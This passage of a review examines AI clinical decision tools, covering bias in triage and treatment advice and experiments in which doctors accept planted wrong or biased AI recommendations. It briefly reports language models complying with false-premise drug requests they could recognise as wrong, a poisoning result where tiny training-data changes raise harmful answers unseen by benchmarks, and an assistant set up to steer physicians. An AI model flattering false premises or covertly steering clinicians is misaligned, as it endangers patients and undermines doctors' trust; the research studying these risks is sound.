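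One way to reduce random variation between answers is to make the model give its most probable answer every time. *Counterfactual Auditing of Bias in Open-Source Large Language Models for Clinical Triage* (2026) does this and adds one phrase at a time about the patient's background or circumstances. It also instructs the model to ignore such details and judge severity alone. Homelessness, for instance, can be a legitimate reason to change a discharge plan, but it cannot justify a different severity score under that instruction.

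Social circumstances may now be a bigger problem than race. Young and Matthews review one audit that judged models' triage against what later happened to patients. In that audit, a history of mental illness, homelessness or drug use led to harmful changes in priority, while race, language and insurance did not. This would fit both the large 2025 study, which covered homelessness, and the pain study, which did not. But it is only one audit, and the pain study also used different models and a narrower task.

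Doctors' decisions are also a biased standard for testing these tools. US patients from racial and ethnic minorities get less treatment for pain than white patients do, and in one sample half of the white medical students and junior doctors believed false claims about biological differences between Black and white people. If a tool gives the same advice for similar patients regardless of race, a clinician's overrides could reintroduce bias.

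### Why a model may not be an independent second opinion

A doctor who asks a language model for a second opinion describes the case in her own words and often includes her diagnosis, so her question may already contain some of her errors.

*When helpfulness backfires*, a 2025 study, asked five older models to write false drug advice that made sense only if a brand-name drug and its generic were different medicines. Although the models could identify the two as the same drug, GPT-4, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini complied in all 50 cases, and the most resistant model, Llama 3 70B, refused in only 21. A doctor would rarely knowingly base a request on a false premise, but she could easily do so by mistake. If Ruth Hale's doctor types "post-operative pneumonia, which antibiotic?", a model that tends to comply will name an antibiotic without questioning the diagnosis.

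The wording of the question also influenced the newer models in the mental-health audit, though they were more careful. When the researchers asked whether any procedures would help a patient with obsessive-compulsive disorder, 95% of answers recommended deep brain stimulation, which involves surgery to implant electrodes, compared with 13% for the open question. As a first treatment, the models rated it −1.8 on the scale from −3 to +3. Of the 408 answers that mentioned it, 382 reserved it for patients whose illness had resisted other treatment. A doctor who is already considering surgery may overlook that restriction and notice only the recommendation.

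The pattern held across the audit. When asked about one type of treatment, the models commonly recommended 777 options, 136 of which (about 18%) they had rated below zero as a first choice. On the open question, they commonly recommended 239 options and had rated 8 of them (about 3%) below zero.

Models also answer doctors and patients differently. They advised consulting a professional in 95% of answers to patients and relatives but 66% of answers to clinicians. For obsessive-compulsive disorder, they recommended an antipsychotic such as risperidone in more than 80% of answers to clinicians and fewer than 20% of answers to everyone else, and they were more likely to give clinicians a dose with it. These differences are largely sensible, since a doctor can use a dose and doesn't need advice to consult a professional. The comparison is imperfect because the clinician's version of each case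 always named the diagnosis and the other versions often didn't. But doctors normally name the diagnosis when they write, and if a doctor names the wrong disease, the model gives specific and fluent advice about treating it.

Asking a second model may not help much to detect product bias. The five models in the Nature Health study came from four developers but largely favoured the same products. A doctor who compared two of them would usually have found the same brand at the top of both lists and might reasonably have taken that as confirmation.

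### Harmful recommendations

Most of the biases above move a recommendation between acceptable options, but other tests check for answers that could injure someone. Nordqvist (2026), in *Safety reminders reduce unsafe choices in a clinical AI study*, reports on another Mount Sinai-led experiment, in which 20 models responded to prepared clinical instructions. The models made potentially harmful choices in 16.6% of tests, and in 10.1% when the prompt included a brief safety reminder. These rates depend on which instructions the researchers prepared, and the study did not measure injuries or how often harmful decisions occur in practice.

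A tool can treat patient groups equally and still be unsafe for all of them. UCSF CODEX's *Insights from CODEX Director Sumant Ranji, MD, SFHM* reports that in a test of ChatGPT Health, OpenAI's consumer health product, the advice on how urgently to seek care did not show the biases seen in other studies. The product still failed to triage some medical emergencies accurately, though it did better when the case included vital signs or laboratory results. This suggests that doctors can reduce such errors by supplying these measurements, but doing so won't help them detect whether a tool favours one of two suitable drugs.

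### From a model's answer to a prescription

None of these studies shows that a doctor prescribed anything differently. The Mount Sinai team did not examine whether the changed recommendations affected prescriptions, patients' decisions, costs or health. A shift of 12.6 points in the advice would normally lead to a smaller shift in prescribing, because doctors don't consult a tool every time or always follow it. In a hypothetical case where doctors consulted the tool for half of the relevant prescriptions, and the change in its advice carried through to 60% of those, the advertised drug's share of prescriptions would rise by about 3.8 percentage points. Finding the real figures requires experiments with clinicians or records from tools in use.

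The product a doctor uses may also behave differently from the model the researchers tested. Most tests send the model only a question, while commercial products add hidden instructions, web search and a memory of earlier conversations. Wójcik, Domienik-Karłowicz and Rulkiewicz (2026), in *Synthetic gatekeeping in health chatbots*, argue that researchers should test the whole product, including its links and buttons. In their example, two chatbots give identical advice, but one lets the user book an affiliated clinic with one click. A test of the text alone would score them the same. For Ruth Hale, the equivalent is an answer that presents both blood thinners fairly but has a button below it that orders only one of them.

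Wójcik and colleagues searched for direct evidence that health chatbots steer people towards their owners' or funders' products. They found five studies of health chatbots' answers or use, and none established that this happens. One found that language models' answers were less commercially biased than those from an ordinary web search. This comparison is useful because many doctors would otherwise use web search, but it is weak reassurance because so few researchers have studied the question.

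A clean result doesn't rule out a problem either. In one experiment that Wójcik and colleagues cite, changing as little as 0.001% of a model's medical training text made harmful answers more common, while its scores on standard benchmarks stayed the same. A good result can also go out of date without the hospital knowing. Only five of the 41 models in the mental-health audit came with a dated version that the researchers could hold fixed, and developers can update some of the others without telling anyone.

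## Experiments in which clinicians receive wrong advice

Researchers measure how often clinicians accept wrong advice by having doctors work through cases with a tool that is sometimes wrong. In most of these experiments, they plant the errors, so they know which advice a careful doctor should reject.

### Experience and misleading suggestions

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues tested 27 radiologists with slight to extensive experience. Each radiologist read 50 mammograms and rated them on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a mammogram looks. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating, which the researchers presented as an AI system's output. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system. Twelve of the next 40 were wrong.

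When the suggestion was correct, radiologists in all three experience groups gave the correct rating about 80% of the time. When it was wrong, the least experienced were correct in 20% of cases, the moderately experienced in 25% and the most experienced in 46%. The least experienced were also more likely than the others to follow a suggested rating that was too high, which would tend to lead to unnecessary further tests.

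At these rates, the least experienced group would have rated about 62% of the 40 mammograms correctly and the most experienced about 71%. A reader who copied every suggestion would have scored 70%.

The experiment shows that a suggestion can greatly change a radiologist's rating. It compared correct suggestions only with incorrect ones, so it doesn't show how much worse the radiologists did than they would have done unaided. Some neighbouring BI-RADS categories lead to the same follow-up, so not every wrong rating would have changed a woman's care.

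### A tool that gets worse

The mammography system made errors at a steady rate. A hospital's tool can also deteriorate, and the clinician overseeing it is supposed to notice. Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) tested this with heart sounds in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*.

Of the 48 participants, all of whom the paper calls physicians, 18 were final-year medical students, 19 were resident doctors, who work under supervision, and 11 were experienced doctors. They listened through headphones to 40 recordings and classified each as normal or abnormal. The screen showed a picture of the sound, and a tool recommended one of the two answers. The researchers told participants that the tool had been 96% accurate in validation, but they had edited its recommendations to become less accurate with each block of ten recordings.

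| Block | Correct recommendations | Normal sounds labelled abnormal | Abnormal sounds labelled normal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 of 10 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 6 of 10 | 3 | 1 |
| 3 | 5 of 10 | 3 | 2 |
| 4 | 0 of 10 | 5 | 5 |

In the last block, the picture also came from a different recording than the sound, as an extra clue that something had gone wrong.

Participants' accuracy with the tool fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. Every recommendation in the last block was wrong, so 58% accuracy means that they rejected 58% of the wrong advice, compared with the 50% expected from random guessing.

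Half of the participants had to classify the sound and rate their confidence before they saw the tool's answer, and could then change their answer. The researchers had predicted that this approach, called cognitive forcing, would help people catch the tool's errors, but it brought no overall gain. In the last block, participants who judged first scored 52%, compared with 65% for those who saw the tool's answer first.

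With only 24 people in each group and widely varying scores, a difference of that size in a single block could be chance, so it doesn't prove that judging first does harm. But the trial undermines the idea that an independent first judgement is enough protection. The judge-first group's initial answers were about as accurate in the last block as in the first, so harder recordings or mismatched pictures can't explain why their final answers got worse. They often had the right answer and changed it after seeing the tool's.

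Given what the researchers had told them, it was reasonable for participants to give up their own answer. Suppose a doctor is right about 80% of heart sounds and believes that the tool is right about 96%. If their mistakes are unrelated, she should expect to disagree with the tool on about two in ten recordings, and the tool should be right in 86% of those disagreements, so switching to its answer is sensible. In the last block, though, the same doctor would have disagreed with the tool on about eight in ten recordings, which is a strong reason to doubt the 96%.

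Only six of the 48 participants (12.5%) reported without prompting that the tool had become less reliable, and 18 (37.5%) did so when the researchers asked directly about changes. In the judge-first group, participants' confidence in their first answers fell from block to block, although those answers were no less accurate. Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that the advertised accuracy led participants to question themselves instead of the tool. Even if each doctor blamed her own hearing, a hospital that counted disagreements with the tool would see them rise from two in ten to eight in ten.

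Many participants were students, but the result held when the researchers adjusted for work experience and self-rated skill. The artificial setting is a bigger problem, because participants had no patient to examine and no other test results, and few real tools go from 90% to 0% accuracy within 40 cases. Tools in use may fail more subtly, which would be harder to notice, or more slowly, which would give colleagues time to discuss what they had seen.

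### Training, and whether the AI is to blame

Hospitals can respond to such findings by teaching doctors how AI fails. In the summer of 2025, Qazi and colleagues' trial, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, recruited 44 doctors in Pakistan who had already completed 20 hours of training on what language models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the answers critically.

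Each doctor had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations along with conventional resources. For half of the doctors the recommendations were unaltered, and for the other half the researchers had inserted errors in the recommendations for three of the six cases. NEJM Clinician describes the errors as clinically significant and reports that about 70% of participants in each group consulted the model.

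Three doctors who did not know which group a participant belonged to graded the answers on the list of possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against each, and the proposed next steps. Participating doctors who received unaltered recommendations scored 85% on average, and those who received flawed ones scored 73%. After adjustment, the gap was 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8 to 20). For the top diagnosis alone, the adjusted gap was 18 points.

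These averages include the three cases in which both groups received sound advice. If the groups did equally well on those, the planted errors lowered scores by an average of about 28 points in the cases that contained them. The age of the model matters little here, because the researchers inserted the errors themselves.

The trial shows that wrong advice can still mislead doctors after 20 hours of training. It had no untrained group, so it can't show whether the training helped. Untrained doctors might have done even worse.

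Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu object that any wrong information would have lowered the doctors' scores. The same errors in a textbook or a colleague's note would have done so too, and nobody would have called that automation bias. This is a fair criticism of what the trial claims to measure. To isolate a bias towards machines, the researchers would have needed another group of doctors who received the same wrong advice under a human colleague's name.

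The objection matters more for the choice of remedy than for patient safety. A missed error does the same harm whether the doctor trusts software in particular or plausible text in general. But if the problem is trust in plausible text, a course on language models would be too narrow, and doctors would need practice in testing any diagnosis they are given.

### Mistakes that real tools make

Errors that researchers plant may be easier or harder to spot than the ones software makes by itself. Two experiments published in 2026 used tools whose errors were not planted.

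In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) studied an everyday task in pathology, estimating what percentage of the cells in a tissue sample are tumour cells. The estimate matters because a DNA test on a sample with too few tumour cells can give a false negative and lead to the wrong treatment. The researchers counted an estimate as correct if it was on the same side of 25% as the true percentage, because 25% is the minimum for one common type of test.

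The 28 participants routinely worked with pathology samples, and more than half had over 15 years' experience. They assessed 20 images alone and, two weeks later, the same 20 with an AI tool. The tool was trained on one collection of breast cancer images, and the study included images from other collections. It was highly accurate on about half of the images and made substantial errors on the rest. The screen marked the cells that the tool had detected, so participants could check them.

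With the tool, the typical error in participants' estimates fell from 13.6 to 11.7 percentage points when they had unlimited time, and from 15.3 to 12.2 when they had ten seconds. In 67 of the 560 assisted assessments, however, participants changed their verdict at the 25% line to agree with the tool. They corrected a mistake in 29 of those cases and replaced a correct verdict with a wrong one in 38.

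The 38 correct answers that became wrong are 7% of the 560 assisted assessments. Because the 560 include every case in which the tool was right, the 7% is not the share of wrong advice that participants accepted, and it doesn't show that the effect was milder than in the mammography results. Some of the 38 changes may also have had nothing to do with the tool, since experts' estimates on this task are known to vary widely. No group repeated the task without the tool, so we can't tell how many answers would have changed anyway.

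Most of the influence took the form of anchoring. The usual measure is the weight of advice, the share of the distance between a person's first estimate and the advice that she then moves:

*weight of advice* = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

If a pathologist first estimates 20%, sees the tool's estimate of 40% and settles on 30%, she has given the advice a weight of 0.5. Her estimate has crossed the 25% threshold even though she did not adopt the tool's figure. On a variant of this measure, participants' average weight was 0.51. They moved towards the tool's estimate even when it was wrong, although less than when it was right. More experienced participants relied on the tool less, and those who felt more confident while using it relied on it more.

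Research cited by Rosbach and colleagues suggests that advice from a machine carries extra weight, which bears on the objection that any wrong information misleads. People moved about 30% of the way towards another person's advice. In a separate study they moved about 45% of the way towards an algorithm's, and in another, general practitioners estimating cancer risk moved 54%. The tasks differed, so the comparison is loose.

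The ten-second limit also tests the FDA's claim that urgency makes automation bias worse. Participants changed correct answers to wrong ones equally often with and without the countdown, 19 of 280 in each condition. When they did so, their final estimates were off by an average of 28 percentage points with the countdown and 19 without it. The average weight they gave the tool was also higher with the countdown, at 0.54 compared with 0.48. These results partly support the FDA's claim, although a countdown for a single image is a poor imitation of a crowded emergency department.

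The second study, *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026), has a control that the others lack. Thirteen family doctors in Madrid held 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients played by a language model. The researchers deliberately chose difficult cases. In 140 consultations, a commercial assistant listened to the conversation and displayed possible diagnoses. In the other 120, it ran in the background and the doctor saw none of its output.

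Doctors could submit up to three diagnoses. After adjustment, these included a correct diagnosis in 62% of consultations without the assistant and 75% with it. The gain in the accuracy of the doctor's first choice was smaller and statistically inconclusive. Consultations took about 11% longer with the assistant.

Doctors could see a wrong leading suggestion from the assistant in 51 consultations, and their first diagnosis matched it in 29 of these (57%). When the wrong suggestion was hidden, doctors still reached the same wrong diagnosis in 19 of 47 consultations (40%), so automation bias can't explain all of the matches. The adjusted difference of 17 percentage points is the better estimate of the suggestion's influence. Its 95% confidence interval runs from −3 to 37, so the data are consistent with no effect or a large one.

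Doctors did about 8 points worse with the assistant in the easiest quarter of cases and 44 points better in the hardest quarter. This is weak evidence that the tool helps with hard cases and distracts doctors from easy ones, though that is plausible. The researchers ranked the cases by how well the unassisted doctors in the same study had done. A case in which those doctors happened to be lucky counted as easy, and the assisted doctors would then tend to look worse by comparison.

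Two features of the study favor the assistant. One of the three authors is affiliated with Medsys AI, which makes the assistant, and the unassisted doctors were not allowed to look anything up, although they could in a real clinic.

### Missing warnings in drafted replies

Doctors also check text that AI writes for them. More than 100 health systems use language models to draft replies to patients' messages, according to Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages*, and a doctor reviews each draft before sending it. In a 2025 experiment, Biro and colleagues asked 20 primary care doctors from the Baltimore and Washington area to review 18 such drafts. Four contained a planted error:

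- a misspelt drug name;
- out-of-date advice on COVID-19 vaccination;
- a reply that overlooked urgent signs of a possible blood clot;
- a reply that treated a child's diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes, as a stomach bug.

epocrates, a medical reference service, reports that between 13 and 15 of the 20 doctors failed to deal adequately with each error. Only five flagged the child's ketoacidosis, and only one doctor corrected all four drafts. Between 35% and 45% sent the flawed drafts without changing a word. Afterwards 90% said they trusted the AI's performance and 75% believed that the drafts were safe to use.

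The two most dangerous drafts were harmful because they left something out. If Ruth Hale had written to her doctor about a swollen leg and the draft had recommended rest and a follow-up appointment, each sentence might have been reasonable, but the doctor would have had to notice that the draft didn't tell Hale to go to hospital. *For the record*, a review of voice technology that writes clinical notes, explains that omissions are particularly hard to spot because the reader has to recognise what is absent.

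In the same review, human checking worked much better on notes produced by speech recognition, cutting clinically significant errors from 63.6% to 7.8%. A likely reason is that a transcription error, unlike a fluent reply about a stomach bug, often leaves a phrase that makes no sense or contradicts what the reviewer remembers.

Biro's experiment had no group of doctors who wrote their own replies. Some doctors might have mistaken the child's illness for a stomach bug even without a draft. The results therefore show that doctors reviewing the drafts let most of these errors through, but not how many more errors doctors would make with drafts than without them.

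### Unsafe doses that doctors stopped

Doctors resist bad advice in some conditions. *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* (Festor, Nagendran and colleagues, 2025) tested 38 intensive care doctors in a mock ward with a patient mannequin, a monitor, a paper chart and a researcher who played the nurse. Each doctor saw six patients with sepsis and prescribed hourly doses of fluid and of a vasopressor, a drug that raises blood pressure. A screen then showed doses that the researchers had made up and attributed to an AI tool. Four of the six recommendations were safe and two were dangerous. One of the dangerous recommendations was to sharply increase the vasopressor for a patient whose blood pressure was already high.

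The researchers asked whether the doctor would stop the recommended dose if a machine were about to give it automatically. Doctors stopped 83% of the unsafe recommendations. The paper's summary gives a rejection rate of 92%, but that includes doctors who only asked for a senior opinion and did not stop the dose. A senior colleague would probably have stopped it, so 92% may be a fair estimate of what a team would catch, but it overstates what individual doctors caught.

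Doctors also stopped 29% of the safe recommendations, but their review was still worthwhile because two in every six recommendations were unsafe. By the break-even rule from the calculation of scattered errors, a doctor who stops 83% of the unsafe recommendations at that rate can stop up to about 41% of the safe ones before her review adds more errors than it removes. If only 5% of recommendations were unsafe, the limit would be about 4%. But stopping a safe recommendation does no harm if the doctor replaces it with another safe dose, as with the two blood thinners.

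Both this study and the judge-first half of the heart-sound trial had doctors commit to an answer before they saw the tool's, yet the results were very different. Several features of the intensive care study made its errors easier to catch:

- The unsafe doses were extreme. According to the companion paper, *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI*, doctors who tried out the cases beforehand agreed with 93% of the safe and unsafe labels.
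- A dose is a number, so a doctor who has just written down a low one can see how far away the tool's is. "Abnormal" contradicts "normal" equally whether the error is slight or gross.
- The researchers told the doctors that nobody had yet tested the tool on current patients. In the heart-sound trial they advertised 96% accuracy.
- The doctors all had recent experience in intensive care and worked under no time pressure.

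A hospital can tell staff plainly how little testing a tool has had, and can make the software show how far a recommended dose is from the current one. It cannot control how obvious the tool's errors are.

The researchers also measured how far each doctor's own prescription moved towards the tool's, and found no significant difference between safe and unsafe recommendations. A doctor could therefore refuse a dangerous dose but still raise her own, and a reviewer who only counted overrides would record this as a success.

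Eye-tracking glasses gave usable data for half of the doctors. These doctors looked at unsafe recommendations 37% more than at safe ones, but they didn't look more at the tool's explanations, and they didn't go back to the monitor or the chart. They seem to have recognised the danger by comparing the dose with the plan they already had. That works when a dose is wildly wrong, but they would probably have missed an error more often if spotting it required a second look at the chart.

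Doctors also resist good advice. Sánchez describes an older trial in which doctors with access to GPT-4 scored 76% on diagnostic reasoning and those without it scored 74%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The model alone scored 92%, so the doctors with access must have ignored or misused a lot of correct advice.

### From planted errors to practice

The tools in these experiments were wrong far more often than a hospital would tolerate in most software. The studies also differ in what they compared the misled clinicians with.

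| Study | Share of advice that was wrong | What the researchers compared it with |
|---|---|---|
| Dratsch and colleagues | 30% after the first ten cases | Correct advice |
| Schlicker and colleagues | 50% over the four blocks | More accurate advice and, for half of the group, their own first answers |
| Qazi and colleagues | 50% in the misled group | Unaltered advice |
| Rosbach and colleagues | Substantial errors on about half of the images | The same experts two weeks earlier |
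| Cusacovich and colleagues | 38% | The same assistant, hidden from the doctor |
| Biro and colleagues | 22% | Nothing |
| Festor and colleagues | 33% | Safe advice and the doctors' own first doses |

Researchers plant many errors so that each clinician meets enough of them in a manageable number of cases. If the mammography tool had been wrong in 5% of cases, each radiologist would have had to read 240 mammograms to meet 12 errors, and few would volunteer for that. But with so many errors, the average score in such an experiment is a poor guide to the tool's effect in a hospital. In the trial of trained doctors, the planted errors lowered scores by perhaps 28 points per flawed case and therefore by 14 points overall. With a tool that was wrong in 5% of cases, the same doctors would lose about 1.4 points overall, and the benefit of the tool's good advice could easily outweigh that loss.

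The share of wrong advice that clinicians accept is more useful than the average score, but it too can change outside the laboratory. It may well rise, because vigilance tends to fall when a tool is rarely wrong. Biro and colleagues suspected that their participants had already become less vigilant because most of the 18 drafts were sound. Clinicians who see one error in a hundred drafts could be even less vigilant.

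Other features of these experiments make clinicians look worse than they are. Most participants could not examine the patient, order a test, ask a colleague or wait a few hours, and no one would be harmed if they were careless. Ruth Hale's doctor might accept "pneumonia" in the evening and reconsider the next morning, when the antibiotics have not helped. An experiment that ends with the first diagnosis would record only the doctor's mistake. In the mock intensive care ward, doctors who could ask for senior help often did, so the researchers could report a second, higher figure.

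Nobody knows how far these distortions cancel out, so an acceptance rate from one of these experiments can't be used as an estimate for any hospital. In a review of the evidence, Sánchez rates the evidence that reliance on AI causes harm as a signal from single studies or studies with limited designs, which does not establish how large or lasting the harm is. Sánchez finds stronger evidence of benefit in randomised trials with real patients, including trials of AI in breast screening and colonoscopy. Both findings can be true if the tools' errors are rare.

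The experiments are more convincing when they compare results under the same artificial conditions, as with the gap between new and veteran radiologists, or the finding that judging heart sounds before seeing the advice did not help. They also show that qualified clinicians may not keep to an answer they know is right, since some participants gave up correct answers.

All of these experiments scored clinicians against a correct answer, such as a diagnosis, a percentage or a safe dose range, so none could have detected a bias towards one of Ruth Hale's two blood thinners.

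## Experiments in which the advice is systematically biased

Researchers have also tested advice that errs in the same direction for one kind of patient. In experiments with diagnoses, emergency calls and an invented drug, clinicians mostly followed the biased advice.

### Models that overdiagnosed one disease

*Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment with 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. Each saw cases of acute respiratory failure, with symptoms, test results and a chest X-ray, and judged how likely the cause was to be pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD), a long-term lung disease. Two cases came without AI, to measure how well the clinicians did alone. In six others, a model scored each disease from 0 to 100.

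In three of those six cases, the model was deliberately biased. Syfrah, a website that reproduces trial registrations, describes three versions of the biased model. One always gave pneumonia a high score in patients aged 80 or over, another always gave heart failure a high score in patients with a body mass index of 30 or more, and the third always gave COPD a high score when the X-ray had gone through a particular image filter. Each clinician saw only one of these versions, and its scores for the other two diseases were normal. Participants did not know which kind of model they were seeing.

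Without AI, the clinicians were right 73% of the time. The ordinary model raised their accuracy by 2.9 percentage points and the biased one lowered it by 11.3. According to The Hospitalist, a magazine for hospital doctors, most of the loss was in specificity, meaning that clinicians diagnosed diseases the patients did not have. Accuracy on the disease with biased scores probably fell by more than 11 points. The registration defines accuracy over all three diseases, so if accuracy held steady on the two with normal scores, it would have fallen by about 34 points on the third.

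Half of the clinicians also got an explanation for every score above 50, in the form of a heatmap marking the regions of the X-ray that had most affected the score. Malcom and Smith report in *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* that the heatmaps highlighted irrelevant features, such as low bone density in patients over 80. The researchers meant this to be an obvious clue, but the clinicians' accuracy still fell by 9.1 points. The difference of 2.3 points between the groups was not statistically significant (95% confidence interval −2.7 to 7.2). The heatmaps may have helped a little, but even a gain of 7 points would have left clinicians less accurate than they were with no tool.

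Nearly 67% of the participants did not know that models could be systematically biased, according to the trade publication Healthcare Dive. This helps explain the heatmap result. A doctor who sees bone highlighted on a pneumonia case could just as easily wonder what she has missed as conclude that the model is at fault. Each participant also saw only three biased cases, far too few to work out that the model was reacting to age.

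The result is a problem for the FDA's fourth criterion, which relies on clinicians reviewing the basis for a recommendation. But the result applies to only one type of explanation, and Jabbour and colleagues suggested that text might work better than images. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, Vicente and Matute (2026) describe the evidence on explanations as mixed, with some studies finding that they reduce over-reliance and others that they increase it.

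### Instructions and neutral flags

The wording of biased advice can also affect how much it sways clinicians' decisions. In *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making*, Adam, Balagopalan and colleagues (2022) gave 438 clinicians from US and Canadian hospitals eight summaries of calls to a fictional crisis line, each about a man in a mental health emergency. For each call, the clinicians had to send either medical help or the police, and were told to choose the police only if they believed the man might turn violent. The researchers randomly varied whether the man was white or Black, and whether the summary mentioned that he was Muslim.

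Without AI, clinicians were no more likely to call the police for Black or Muslim men than for others. Some groups got advice from a language model that the researchers had trained to suggest calling the police more often for those men. For one group, the advice was worded as an instruction, such as "you should call for police help". That group's odds of calling the police were 1.54 times as high for Black men as for white men, and 1.49 times as high for Muslim men as for men whose religion the summary did not mention. If clinicians had called the police for 40 of every 100 white men, an odds ratio of 1.54 would mean they called for about 51 of every 100 Black men.

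Another group saw the biased model's output as a flag for risk of violence, which left the clinician to decide what to do. In this group, the ratios were 1.12 for Black men and 0.79 for Muslim men, and neither was statistically distinguishable from 1. For Ruth Hale, the equivalent would be a flag reading "possible infection" instead of the instruction "start antibiotics".

For race, a rough comparison suggests that the difference between the two ratios, 1.54 and 1.12, could easily be chance, and their confidence intervals overlap a lot. The same comparison favours the flag more clearly for religion. The best evidence is on how often clinicians followed the biased model at all. An instruction to call the police multiplied the odds of clinicians calling them by 2.82, while a flag had no detectable effect (odds ratio 0.87).

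However, clinicians who saw flags probably made less use of sound advice too. With an unbiased model, an instruction multiplied the odds by 2.74 and a flag by only 1.57. Adam and colleagues suspect that clinicians ignored the biased flag because it appeared unreasonably often. Clinicians might not have noticed a subtler bias.

The model, GPT-2, is very old, but a bigger limitation is that the summaries stated race and religion openly, which may have made clinicians wary of bias. If a name or an accent had suggested them instead, clinicians might have made biased decisions even without AI.

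### When following the advice hides the error

Jabbour's participants never learned what was wrong with their patients, but a doctor who sees how her patients do might eventually discover that a tool is biased. Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026), in *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, tested this in two experiments with 223 people who said they were physicians.

Each physician saw 60 invented patients with an invented disease, one at a time. An AI system had supposedly classified 30 as highly sensitive to a new drug and 30 as having low sensitivity. The physician decided whether to give the drug and then saw whether the patient recovered. The labels were meaningless, and the drug's effect was the same in both groups.

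For 105 of the physicians, the drug was effective. Patients had a 70% chance of recovery with it and 20% without it, so the best policy was to treat everyone. The physicians treated 89% of the "high sensitivity" patients but only 56% of the "low sensitivity" ones. For the other 118 physicians, the drug was useless, and patients had a 70% chance of recovery with or without it. These physicians gave it to 78% of one group and 37% of the other.

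The table estimates what an average physician saw in each set of 30 patients by combining these treatment rates with the recovery rates the researchers programmed.

| | Effective drug, "high" label | Effective drug, "low" label | Useless drug, "high" label | Useless drug, "low" label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treated | 26.8 | 16.7 | 23.5 | 11.0 |
| Treated and recovered | 18.8 | 11.7 | 16.4 | 7.7 |
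| Untreated | 3.2 | 13.3 | 6.5 | 19.0 |
| Untreated and recovered | 0.6 | 2.7 | 4.6 | 13.3 |
| All recoveries | 19.4 | 14.4 | 21.0 | 21.0 |

With the effective drug, about 19 of the "high sensitivity" patients recovered, compared with about 14 of the others. This gap arose only because physicians had withheld the drug more often from the second group, but it looks like evidence that the labels were right. A physician who always followed the labels would have seen an even larger gap, 21 recoveries against 6. She could not have discovered the mistake from her own patients, because she would not have treated anyone with a "low" label.

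The same thing can happen in a hospital. If a tool wrongly rates a group of patients as too frail for an operation and surgeons follow it, they won't find out that some of those patients would have done well. If Ruth Hale's doctor always accepts the blood thinner at the top of the list, she won't learn how her patients do on the other one.

The physicians gave the effective drug to more than half of the "low sensitivity" patients, so they could have compared treated patients across the two groups and found that about 70% recovered in each. But this required them to keep separate counts in their heads while the total recoveries suggested that the groups differed. With only 27 treated patients in one group and 17 in the other, chance alone produces a gap of 14 percentage points or more in recovery rates about a third of the time, so one physician could reasonably have kept some faith in the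 labels. Across 105 physicians, though, such chance differences should mostly have cancelled out.

They did not cancel out in the physicians' opinions. At the end, each physician rated the drug's effectiveness for each group from 0 to 100. For the effective drug, the researchers' correct answer was 50, the difference between 70% and 20%, and the ratings averaged 69.5 for "high sensitivity" patients and 51 for the others. For the useless drug, the correct answer was 0, and the ratings averaged 67.6 and 47.2.

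Total recoveries were the same in both groups, so they can't explain the results for the useless drug. But the physicians had given the drug and then seen a recovery about 16 times among "high sensitivity" patients and 8 times among the others. Vinas and colleagues argue that seeing the two together so often creates the illusion that the drug is working. Physicians who gave more doses tended to rate the useless drug higher, although people who already believed in a drug would also give it more often.

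Part of this may have a simpler explanation, because the ratings for "high sensitivity" patients were close to 70 in both experiments and 70% of treated patients recovered. The physicians may have reported roughly that percentage without considering how patients did without the drug. That would be a general mistake in judging evidence, and the labels would explain only why ratings were about 20 points lower in the other group. No physicians saw the patients without labels, so the experiments can't separate the two effects.

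Vinas and colleagues also concede that deferring to the AI may have been sensible. The disease was unfamiliar, the physicians had no patient histories or guidelines, and nobody told them whether the system had been validated. These are decent reasons for following the labels at first, but they are less convincing for the ratings the physicians gave after watching 60 patients.

Scepticism about AI didn't protect the physicians either. Among the 105 with the effective drug, neither their attitudes to AI nor how reliable they thought this system was predicted how closely they followed the labels. On average they rated the classification 3.65 out of 5 for reliability, although it contained no information. *Subversion of clinical judgment by conversational artificial intelligence*, a randomised trial posted by Barrit, Salvagno and colleagues in October 2026, found that most physicians did not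 notice that an assistant had been set up to steer them.

### Biases that outlast the tool

A hospital can switch off a tool it finds to be biased, but its staff may have picked up the bias by then. Vicente, Matute and colleagues (2025), in *Machine learning systems as mentors in human learning*, asked 86 medical students to classify images of tissue samples by whether most of the cells were dark or light. Half of the students had a tool that was right on 50 of 60 samples and wrong on the ten with one particular mix of cells. All of the students then classified 25 more samples with no tool. Those who had used the tool made more errors on that mix than the other students, both while using it and afterwards.

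These conditions differ greatly from those in a hospital. The students' average age was under 20, nobody told them whether their answers were right, and they counted coloured cells rather than diagnosing patients. Keith Dreyer of the American College of Radiology made a similar complaint about earlier work of this kind, telling Scientific American that "the premise is not consistent with medical imaging".

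However, Vicente and Matute cite a case study by Kwong and colleagues in which a group of practising clinicians unintentionally changed how they made decisions after repeatedly seeing an AI model's predictions. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, a 2024 study of people in general, participants became more biased as they used a biased system, and underestimated how much it had influenced them.

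This would make bias harder for a hospital to detect by comparing a tool's recommendations with what doctors decide unaided. If the doctors have already learned the tool's bias, their decisions will agree with its recommendations. A hospital would get a better comparison by recording its doctors' decisions before it installs the tool.

### The contents and order of a list

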